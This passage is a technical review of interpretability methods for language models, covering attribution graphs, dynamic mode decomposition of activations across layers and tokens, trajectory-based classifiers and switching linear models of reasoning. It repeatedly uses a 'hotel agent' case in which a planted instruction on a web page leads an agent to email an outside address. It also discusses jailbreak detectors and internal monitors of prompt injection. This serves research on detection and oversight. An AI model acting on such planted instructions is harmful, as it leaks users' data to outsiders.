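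$$a_\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_\ell x_\ell),\qquad \hat m_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k.$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read, $a_\ell$ are the strengths of those features, $\hat m_\ell$ is the predicted feed-forward output, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ are the directions in which the features of layer $k$ write to layer $\ell$.

Replacing all the feed-forward networks with these predictions produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest tokens. Errors build up from layer to layer, so, to study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the prediction is wrong. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values in the original model. The outputs then match the original's exactly.

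With these parts fixed, the input to each feature, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier features $s$, the initial token vectors and the corrections. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. These contributions are the edges of the graph. The same calculation wouldn't work with SAE features, because they influence one another through feed-forward networks, whose nonlinear response doesn't divide into separate contributions.

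Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the ones with little influence on the output, which typically eliminates 90 percent of the nodes but loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In one example, they prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete "calc: 36+59=". The graph showed that the model worked out the sum's approximate size and its last digit along separate paths. On one path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 led to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings. That feature promoted sums ending in 5, and together the paths favoured 95.

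The feature for the pair of endings is necessary because a single feature can't recognise a sum in one step. Before the threshold, its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. If $f(x,y)$ is the total, then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

A feature that was active for both 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it couldn't mean "the sum is 5". The model first needs features for specific pairs of digits, and a later layer can then combine the features for pairs that have the same sum.

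Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by reversing the strengths of groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would fail but not the exact answer.

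In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had identified Texas as an intermediate step, although neither the prompt nor the answer named it.

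### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they don't show how often the method works.

Some of the intervention results are also weaker evidence than they appear. An intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

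Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. For the hotel agent, a graph could show that the outside address came from the first hotel page, but not why the heads attended to that page. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add such explanations to the graphs.

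Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations have since described replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. But training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

### The path of the residual stream

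Fernando and Guitchounts described the layers as a path through the space of activations, without labelling any features. The steps from one layer's activations to the next became longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of Llama 3.1 8B. But the activations also became larger, and the angle between successive ones became smaller, so the longer steps in later layers changed the activations' direction less.

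They also plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates against its own rate of change and counted how many times the path circled. The average was 10.7 full turns over the 64 readings, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. These turns alone don't show organised rotation, because almost any series that goes up and down will circle in such a plot, since a value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. Even a random sequence does this if its rates are computed from the sequence itself. The result of about zero therefore suggests that the researchers kept the original rates when they shuffled the layers, in which case their control doesn't rule out ordinary fluctuation as the cause of the turns.

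In another experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the activation at a chosen layer with points from a two-dimensional grid and followed its path from there. They describe the paths as self-correcting, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The grid covered only the first two principal components, so each replacement also erased the activation's other components.

### One linear map per topic

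Kayal and Dashti used DMD to model the change from layer to layer in seven language models. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from anatomy to law. For each model and subject, they pooled all the transitions between successive layers and fitted a single linear map to them.

They measured the error of each prediction relative to the length of the true next state:

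$$e=\frac{\|h_{\ell+1}-Ah_\ell\|}{\|h_{\ell+1}\|}.$$

Each prediction started from the true state at the previous layer, so errors didn't accumulate. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error over all 57 subjects was 0.184. Kayal and Dashti use the formula $1-e^2$ to convert an error $e$ into variance explained. The map explained about 0.99 of the variance for each step between layers 3 and 33. It failed completely on the first transition, with a score of −0.04. It scored only 0.35 and 0.48 on the next two transitions, and 0.73 on the last. The other six models had similar profiles, and Kayal and Dashti conclude that the layer-to-layer map is almost linear except near the input and output. They cite a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues that found near-perfect linear alignment between neighbouring layers.

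The identity baseline, which predicts that the layer does nothing, makes these numbers much less impressive. On the five subjects where Kayal and Dashti tested it, its error was 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the linear map. By their formula, an error of 0.245 at a given step counts as 94 percent of the variance explained.

The share of the change that the map predicts is more informative. The baseline's error is the size of the change itself, relative to the next state. The map reduces the error from 0.245 to 0.190, which leaves about $(0.190/0.245)^2$, or 60 percent, of the squared change unexplained. This figure is rough because both errors are averages over all layers, and the paper gives no separate baseline for the middle ones. But it suggests that the variance explained is high mostly because the residual stream preserves its contents, and that a single linear map misses more than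 half of what the layers add.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both the linear map and the identity baseline. Kayal and Dashti don't describe a test of the error on held-out questions, so some of the linear map's advantage may come from overfitting. But the map's predictions can use only 100 directions, while the identity baseline copies all 2,048 coordinates.

Kayal and Dashti also take kernel DMD's error of 0.64 as support for the linear map. But kernel DMD did worse than predicting no change, so it failed to fit the data, and its failure doesn't show that the layers are linear.

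### Topic fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti then used the 50 modes that contributed most to the activations as a fingerprint of each subject. They treated the modes as spanning a 50-dimensional subspace and compared subspaces by their principal angles $\theta_i$, which extend the angle between two lines to more dimensions:

$$d=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_{50}^2}.$$

Identical subspaces have a distance of zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, the nearest neighbour of a subject belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities or social sciences, 72 percent of the time. Chance would give 24 percent. To check whether the fingerprints were reproducible, the researchers computed one from each half of a subject's questions. For 97 percent of subjects, the nearest fingerprint from the other half was the subject's own. The results were similar across models:

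| Model | Subject matched to its other half | Nearest neighbour in same category | Median variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.987 |

The fingerprints also placed machine learning close to econometrics, computer security and college computer science. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may use the same kind of quantitative reasoning for these subjects, but they might be close only because their questions use similar vocabulary.

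Kayal and Dashti didn't compare the fingerprints with a static alternative, such as a subject's average activation or its main principal components, and they acknowledge that these might group the subjects equally well. One of their results makes this likely. When they used all 100 modes instead of 50, the share of neighbours in the same category was still 72 percent. The subspace spanned by all the modes doesn't depend on how the map divides into modes. With the older formula for the modes, $Uw_j$, it is exactly the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions of the activations, and reordering the layers wouldn't change it. Their version of DMD gives a different subspace, but the difference is probably small because successive states are so similar.

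They also didn't intervene on any of the modes, so the fingerprints show that activations differ systematically between topics, but not that the model uses these directions to answer questions.

### Classifiers that use changes between layers

A classifier can learn from changes between layers without assuming that they are linear. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question followed by one possible answer and recorded the change in its hidden state from each layer to the next, $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, at every token. They trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, to predict from the sequence of changes whether the answer was correct. Subtracting successive states removes content that stays the same, such as much of the information about which token is present. The researchers hoped this would stop the classifier from relying on the wording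 of the training questions.

They trained it on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. The table gives the average accuracy on the other benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
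| Displacements in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Full activations in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Using the order improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points. But the version that ignored order was also a different kind of network, and the sequence ran through both tokens and layers, so the improvement may not come from the order of the layers. Full activations did better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge and worse after training on OpenBookQA, so subtraction doesn't always help. Damirchi and colleagues also tried simpler measures, such as the speed and curvature of the path, but none worked consistently across datasets.

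*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also compares the displacement classifier with a probe whose layer the researchers chose on validation data. The classifier did better on unseen benchmarks for five of six training sets, but after training on ARC-Challenge, it scored 63.2 percent and the probe scored 64.1 percent.

The researchers argue that motion alone isn't enough because the same change can mean different things depending on where it starts. Suppose a model represents how plausible an answer is on a scale where positive values mean "correct". An increase of 1 makes the answer look correct if the state starts at 0, but not if it starts at −2, because it only reaches −1.

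To supply the missing location, they added two inputs to the displacement classifier. One is the nearest of 128 learned reference points, which gives a rough location. The other is the direction of the activation at six layers, without its length. With both additions, accuracy on unseen benchmarks was 7 to 12 points higher than with displacements alone and 10 to 21 points higher than with the linear probe. The direction input mattered more. In a test with one training set, removing it lowered accuracy by up to 5.7 points, while removing the rough location lowered it by at most 2.1.

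The displacements contain most of this information, because adding them up from the bottom gives the current state minus the token's initial vector. The LSTM evidently doesn't use this information well, and making the LSTM four times as wide didn't close the gap. These results therefore show which inputs help a classifier learn, but are weaker evidence about what information a trajectory contains.

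*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses layer trajectories to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The method compares a prompt's activation at each layer with those of known harmless prompts. Harmless prompts stayed close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tended to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The detector was trained without any jailbreaks, but it caught most of them and rarely flagged innocent questions that contained alarming words.

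However, their detector doesn't necessarily model change over layers. They suggest an isolation forest, a kind of outlier detector that treats its inputs as separate measurements. Reordering those inputs in the same way for every prompt would not change its results on average. The detector's advantage over a single-layer probe could therefore come from using many layers, regardless of their order.

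### Named causes and average transformations

An attribution graph gives named causes for one token, while a map fitted by DMD summarises thousands of transitions but has no named causes. Researchers have tried to combine named causes with broader coverage by averaging causal effects over many prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues started with the direct connection between two transcoder features through the residual stream. Its weight, $V_{st}$, is the dot product of everything that feature $s$ writes before feature $t$'s layer with the direction that $t$ reads. This weight is the same for every prompt. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many have large weights between them although they are never active together, so the connection never has any effect. The researchers therefore scaled each weight by how often and how strongly the features occur together:

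$$\frac{\mathbb E[a_sa_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

This removed many unrelated connections. However, some very small weights now ranked highly just because the two features often occurred together. The formula also leaves out connections through attention.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, uses a different average. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer at the same position and all later ones, then averaged over 1,000 prompts:

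$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into vocabulary scores, which gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The effect on a single prompt would depend on how the model was using a concept there, so averaging over prompts isolates the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

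Like DMD, the Jacobian lens summarises many prompts in one linear map. But DMD fits its map to states that occur together, whereas the Jacobian measures what would happen if a state changed. If two features always appear together but only one affects later layers, we can identify which one from the Jacobian but not from DMD.

The lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection. A monitor would need to detect something similar on the first hotel page. When the researchers suppressed the directions that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so these directions affect its behaviour. However, the lens only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

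For the hotel agent, an attribution graph is the best of these methods for investigating why the model wrote the outside address, provided the model has a trained transcoder and the investigator already knows which token to explain. DMD along the layers would need activations from many runs. It might show that runs with a planted instruction differ on average from clean ones, but there is no evidence yet that it would reveal more than comparing the activations directly.

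## Fitting linear dynamics from token to token

The token axis looks better suited to DMD than the layer axis, because it offers many more states and the same weights apply throughout. The basic model is

$$h_{t+1}\approx Ah_t,$$

where all the activations come from the same layer. The main objection is that a transformer doesn't compute its activations this way.

### What the next state depends on

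The activation at position $t+1$ depends on the new token there and, through attention, on every earlier position. Two texts can have nearly identical activations at token 500 and very different ones at token 501, because the next token differs or because an attention head retrieves information from token 20 that the activation at token 500 doesn't contain. A sequence of single activations therefore generally isn't Markov, meaning that the current activation doesn't contain everything from the past that helps predict later ones.

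Researchers can avoid the problem by defining a larger state. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), the state is the representation of the entire token sequence at one layer. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) similarly points out that the output of a model that reads at most $K$ tokens is a Markov chain only if the whole $K$-token context counts as one state.

The objection is stronger against a causal reading of $A$, under which adding a small vector $\delta$ to $h_t$ would change $h_{t+1}$ by $A\delta$. On a fixed text the actual change is exactly zero, because an activation has no effect on the next position's activation at the same layer. Neighbouring activations resemble each other because they draw on the same earlier text, and $A$ summarises this resemblance in the data rather than the mechanism that produces it.

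### Longer histories and token inputs

One reply is delay embedding, which predicts the next activation from several previous ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives this some support. In its account, a one-layer transformer forecasting a physical system reconstructs the system's state from delayed observations. However, a delay model of a language model needs a window that contains the information attention will retrieve. For the hotel agent, a ten-token window at the email call would be enough only if some activation in it still held information from the planted sentence.

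Another reply is to treat the new token as a known input:

$$h_{t+1}\approx Ah_t+Bu_{t+1},$$

where $u_{t+1}$ is the token's initial vector. This deals with the new word but not with distant text. It also assumes that a token has the same effect in every context. As in the two-state example, that is only an approximation for hidden Markov models, which *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses as simple models of natural text.

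The most modest reply is that $A$ can be a useful summary of activations even if it isn't the mechanism, but such a summary may still miss what matters for the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies two ways this can happen. If every text produced the same hidden state, predicting the next state would be trivial but wouldn't help predict the next token. Hidden states can also move in directions that the final conversion to vocabulary scores ignores, so errors in those directions have no visible effect on the next token.

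The same work distinguishes predictions that start from the true state each time from predictions that start from the previous prediction. In the second kind, errors can accumulate. Suppose each step adds an error of at most 0.01. The total error after 100 steps is at most 1 if the map never increases the distance between two states, but it can reach about 26 if the map can increase that distance by 5 percent per step. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast far ahead.

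### DMD on embeddings of text

An early study, *Representations Matter* (Akrout, 2023), applied DMD to generated text without using the language model's activations. It compared 238 biographies written by GPT-3 with the corresponding Wikipedia passages. A separate embedding model converted each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and DMD modeled how these vectors changed from one sentence to the next. For biographies in which GPT-3 had made major errors, the Wikipedia passages had more long-lasting modes than the generated ones. But the generated biographies averaged only eight sentences, few enough for DMD to fit the transitions exactly. The number of modes also can't exceed the number of transitions, so a longer passage may have more modes just because of its length.

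In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) moved from sentences to tokens and used prediction errors to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They added some nonlinear functions of the embeddings, then fitted one linear map to factual text and another to hallucinated text. They classified a new text by which map predicted its embeddings better. On one dataset, they fitted the maps to 2,000 entries and tested them on 8,000 others. This is a legitimate use of DMD as a summary because it doesn't require either map to describe how the language model works.

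However, the maps could classify text correctly without using its order. Suppose the embeddings in one class are independent draws around an average $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best linear map is then

$$A=\frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2},$$

which always predicts a multiple of $\mu$. If the two classes have different averages, their maps will have different errors even though there are no dynamics to find. Wilson and Akrout show that the two leading static components hardly separate factual from hallucinated text, but their maps use 500 components, so this comparison is uneven.

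Another problem is that they computed their embeddings with Llama 3 after changing its attention so that each token could also attend to later ones. An embedding could therefore already contain information about the token the map was supposed to predict.

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, extended the method to unsafe text, with separate maps for prompts and responses. Their best F1 on the Aegis benchmark was 77.0 percent. For a guard model that its developers had fine-tuned for the task, they quote 86.8 percent in one place and 80.8 percent in another. On the BeaverTails benchmark, the best F1 for texts of at least 150 tokens was 86.7 percent with prompts and responses, and 83.4 percent with prompts alone, so the topic of the request may provide much of the signal. Their experiments varied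 the embedding model, the text length and the use of prompts, but none shuffled the tokens.

### How DMDIntel ranks words

Joshi and colleagues applied DMD to activations inside the language model. DMDIntel, their method from August 2026, ranks the words of a text by their importance to the model's classification of it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging product reviews, detecting hateful posts and detecting fake news. The method has five steps:

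1. Run the classification prompt without any text to classify, and record the resulting vector $b$. Subtract $b$ from the vector at every token of the real text, to remove what the prompt template contributes. These vectors are the outputs of one layer's feed-forward network, not the full residual stream.
2. Choose the layer. From the middle of the model upwards, compute how similar the token vectors are to $b$ before the subtraction. Among layers with an average cosine similarity below 0.25, take the one just before the steepest rise. The aim is a layer that still represents the text more than the instructions.
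3. Apply DMD, with or without delays, to the sequence of vectors from that layer.
4. Keep five modes, ranked either by their initial amplitude or by their average amplitude over the text.
5. Project the change at each token, $\Delta h_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$, onto the five modes $\phi_i$, and add up the sizes of the projections:

$$s_t=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{|\langle\Delta h_t,\phi_i\rangle|}{\|\phi_i\|}.$$

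Words with higher scores rank as more important. The vector $b$ cancels in $\Delta h_t$, so subtracting it affects the ranking only by changing the modes. The eigenvalues don't appear in the score and matter only for selecting modes by average amplitude, so the method makes little direct use of how fast each pattern grows or fades.

### DMDIntel against principal components

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 texts per dataset, each 15 to 100 tokens long. As a reference, they had GPT-4.1 rank up to 20 words in each text by their importance to the label. Two people also ranked words in 100 texts per dataset, and their rankings agreed with GPT-4.1's almost as well as with each other's.

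Recall is the share of the reference words that a method places in its top 20 for reviews, or its top 10 for the other two datasets. The PCA baseline uses the same scoring formula with five principal components instead of five modes. In a second test, the researchers masked the highest-ranked words and measured how many percentage points the classifier's accuracy fell. They did not report this test for fake news.

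| Model and class | Recall, PCA | Recall, DMDIntel | Accuracy drop, PCA | Accuracy drop, DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, negative reviews | 0.66 | 0.68 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, positive reviews | 0.73 | 0.76 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama, hateful posts | 0.60 | 0.64 | 56.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama, fake news | 0.70 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Qwen, negative reviews | 0.69 | 0.69 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, positive reviews | 0.74 | 0.76 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
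| Qwen, hateful posts | 0.60 | 0.64 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, fake news | 0.68 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Mistral, negative reviews | 0.65 | 0.68 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Mistral, positive reviews | 0.70 | 0.75 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Mistral, hateful posts | 0.67 | 0.65 | 51.2 | 44.5 |
| Mistral, fake news | 0.72 | 0.74 | – | – |

DMDIntel's recall was higher in ten of the twelve settings, by 0.03 on average over all twelve. It also beat two established gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, in every setting. But high recall is easy to achieve on short texts. For one complaint about a noisy phone, DMDIntel's list for Llama contained 19 words, nearly every content word in the text.

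The masking test is more informative about the model, because it measures which words the classifier depends on, while the reference rankings reflect what GPT-4.1 considers important. PCA caused a larger accuracy drop than DMDIntel in seven of the nine settings, and its average drop was 29.7 points, compared with 26.9 for DMDIntel. In Joshi and colleagues' own results, DMDIntel had the smallest drop of the three methods tested in four settings, although they write that it consistently came first or second.

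The small advantage in recall may not come from time order either. Joshi and colleagues tried four versions of DMDIntel and reported the best one for each dataset, but PCA had only one version. Subtracting $b$ also matters, because without it DMDIntel's recall on reviews was within 0.02 of PCA's for all three models. Ordinary PCA already subtracts the average activation, so subtracting $b$ may only give DMD the same correction.

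Adding delays raised recall by at most 0.02 on reviews. On the other two datasets, it never raised recall and sometimes lowered it by 0.01 or 0.02. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations for hateful posts are therefore close to Markov. Their test can't establish this, because a method can rank words well without predicting the next activation well.

They also report that DMD reconstructed the activations with a relative error of 6 to 13 percent, and conclude that the linear approximation is quite accurate. But they measured the error on the same sequences they used for fitting, and these were short enough that DMD could fit the activations closely in any order. DMDIntel ranks words quickly, needing only one pass through the model, but its results give no clear evidence that the order of the activations adds anything to a static analysis.

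### Extrapolating from the last three words

Extrapolation along a straight line avoids overfitting, because it has no matrix to estimate. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, used it in June 2026 to study how people read. For each word, Barenholtz fitted a line through the activations of the previous three words, extended it by one step, and measured the distance to the actual activation. Working out the least-squares fit gives a fixed formula for the predicted activation:

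$$\hat h_t=\frac{4h_{t-1}+h_{t-2}-2h_{t-3}}{3}.$$

Barenholtz tested whether this extrapolation error predicts reading times better than surprisal alone. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding text, and people generally read surprising words more slowly. The test used 845,479 reading times from 181 people who read ten stories word by word. The activations came from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI.

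Surprisal and extrapolation error were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.044, and each helped to predict reading times. Words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error took about 4 percent longer to read than words low on both. Words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error took only about 0.8 percent longer. Many words in this last group were connecting words such as "and" or "that", which are easy to predict but start a new part of the sentence. Extrapolation error also improved reading-time predictions with two Pythia models, which represent token positions differently from GPT-2.

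Another test used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Extrapolation error improved predictions here too when the line ran through three or seven words, but not when it ran through five. The test included only 24 sentences, and the effect weakened when the analysis allowed each sentence its own average reading time.

Barenholtz also checked whether extrapolation error just measures how much the activation changes. In GPT-2, larger changes went with faster reading and larger extrapolation errors with slower reading, so the two measures weren't interchangeable. In Pythia, both measures were related to reading speed in the same direction.

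The study's measure of whether activations keep moving in the same direction is harder to interpret. At layer 6, the absolute cosine similarity between the direction of the fitted line and the next change was 0.44, compared with 0.029 for random vectors. One word later, it was only 0.10. But the line's direction is $h_{t-1}-h_{t-3}$ and the next change is $h_t-h_{t-1}$, so $h_{t-1}$ appears in both with opposite signs. If the activations were independent draws around a common average, the cosine would be about −0.5, giving an absolute value of 0.5. For a five-word line, the same calculation gives 0.45, compared with the 0.39 Barenholtz measured. The high first value could therefore occur without any persistent movement. A shuffled-order control would have revealed this.

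On Barenholtz's account, the language model recomputes its representation from the full context at every word, and its activations are locally smooth because people write with short-range continuity. The reading-time result fits this account. Barenholtz does not claim that the model uses these trajectories, and a linear description of activations can capture a real property of text without describing how the model processes that text.

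### Small differences in reasoning traces

In July 2026, Jaca and colleagues studied how a tiny change to the prompt affects later activations. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. To make the runs repeatable, they always took the most probable next token. They added a very small random vector to the prompt's initial vectors, ran the model again, and compared the two runs token by token.

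In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, while the distance between their activations stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped. In a chaotic system, nearby paths typically separate exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly, so the researchers also counted how many tokens passed before the first difference.

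The linear model with token inputs can produce this pattern. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and $u$ and $u'$ their token vectors. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=A\delta_t+B(u_{t+1}-u'_{t+1}).$$

While the tokens are identical, the second term is zero and the difference can fade. The first different token then makes the difference jump. A linear model without token inputs has no term that could produce this jump. Even with token inputs, the model doesn't predict when the tokens will first differ, because that depends on a near-tie between two candidate tokens.

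Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the change to the prompt had no effect on later tokens. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before it could change a token. With long windows, they diverged late. Late divergence is a problem for delay embedding because a difference far back in the text can change the next token after a long stretch in which the runs look the same.

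They then made recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times when the activations are close together. A diagonal line means that the activations followed similar paths in two passages for several tokens. The plots showed mostly isolated points in the first layer, and short diagonals and blocks in deeper layers. The blocks often matched stretches of text on one topic. Repetitive output, such as a list of suggestions, produced stripes or grids.

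Jaca and colleagues interpret these results as signs of chaos. The sudden jumps are weak evidence for this, because any system that always picks the highest-scoring option can change abruptly when two options are nearly tied. The blocks in the recurrence plots might reflect only which topics are present, which a static feature could detect. The more useful finding for monitoring is that the distance between single activations was noisy, so the researchers had to combine windows of 16 tokens to estimate rates of divergence. They conclude that a single hidden state doesn't capture the state of the system.

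### Controls for claims about token order

Even a study that includes a shuffled-order control can misinterpret it. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) measured the average distance between successive activations and related it to the quality of the generated text. In their table, more than half of the coefficient remained after shuffling (−0.55, compared with −0.96 in the original order), and it was still highly significant, but they write that shuffling reduced the relationship to almost zero. It is plausible that much of the relationship would remain, because the average distance between shuffled activations still measures how widely they are spread. They also don't explain why the coefficient has the opposite sign in their main results.

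A claim that linear dynamics along the token axis reveal something about a language model needs four controls:

1. **Held-out prediction.** The map should predict activations in new texts better than both the identity baseline and the average activation. If neighbouring activations have a correlation of $\rho$ in each coordinate and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the squared error is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ for the identity baseline and $\sigma^2$ for the average. The average is therefore the harder baseline to beat whenever $\rho$ is below one half.
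2. **Shuffled order.** Researchers should shuffle the activations within each text, fit the map again and repeat the whole analysis.
3. **A static method of equal rank.** PCA or a similar method should get the same number of directions, the same preprocessing and the same number of attempts. Five DMD modes and five principal components are not necessarily an equal comparison, because each mode can combine all the directions that DMD kept before selecting the five.
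4. **An intervention.** Researchers should change the activations along a mode and check whether later activations respond as its eigenvalue predicts. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, about 35 percent of the change should remain after ten tokens. The change has to start in a lower layer to reach later positions at the layer under study. A change of the same size in a random direction should have a different effect.

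## State-space models of reasoning steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers treat each sentence of this reasoning as one step and model how the activation changes from sentence to sentence. They fit several linear maps, and a hidden regime determines which one applies.

### One state per sentence

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) compared how far the final layer's activation moves between successive tokens and between successive sentence boundaries. They attribute the token changes, which were mostly small, to syntax. The sentence changes were orders of magnitude larger, and they interpret these as changes in meaning. They also removed the smallest sentence changes from their data, so their model describes only transitions where the activation clearly moved.

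In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) use the activation at the last token of each sentence, where attention can combine information from the whole sentence. Averaging activations over the sentence's tokens gave worse predictions. Most sentences end in a full stop, so using the last token also removes much of the variation due to differing tokens.

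A single linear map may not be enough even for sentences, because it treats every step alike. If activations move towards one region while the model calculates and towards another while it checks its work, a single map fitted to both kinds of step may predict neither accurately.

### How a switching model works

A switching linear dynamical system has $K$ regimes. The regime $s_t$ at step $t$ depends on the previous regime and selects the map that moves the state $x_t$:

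$$P(s_t=j\mid s_{t-1}=i)=T_{ij},\qquad x_t=A_kx_{t-1}+b_k+\text{noise}\quad\text{with }k=s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is an activation, usually compressed to a few dozen numbers. Each regime $k$ has its own map $A_k$, offset $b_k$ and noise covariance, and the noise is normally distributed with mean zero. Researchers estimate the maps from recorded activations, unlike in the Jacobian switching model of Smith and colleagues.

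For example, a state might have one coordinate and two regimes. While the model calculates, $x_t=0.5x_{t-1}$ plus noise, which pulls the state towards 0. While it checks, $x_t=0.5x_{t-1}+2$ plus noise, which pulls the state towards 4. Each regime continues with probability 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose we know that the model is calculating when $x=0$, and the next two states are 1.5 and 3.

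| New state | Prediction if calculating | Prediction if checking | Probability of checking, from states so far | Probability of checking, from both new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first new state fits checking better, but switches are rare, so calculating remains more likely. The second new state makes checking more likely, and also raises the probability that checking had already begun at the first step.

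In practice, neither the regimes nor the maps are known. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first uses the forward-backward algorithm to compute $\gamma_t(k)$, the probability that regime $k$ was active at step $t$ given the whole trace, as in the table's last column. The second refits each map by weighted least squares,

$$(A_k,b_k)=\arg\min_{A,b}\sum_t\gamma_t(k)\,\|x_t-Ax_{t-1}-b\|^2,$$

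and re-estimates the noise. It also sets $T_{ij}$ to the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$, divided by the expected number of moves out of $i$, counting moves that stay in $i$. No round lowers the likelihood of the data, but EM can stop at a local maximum, so different starting guesses can produce different regimes.

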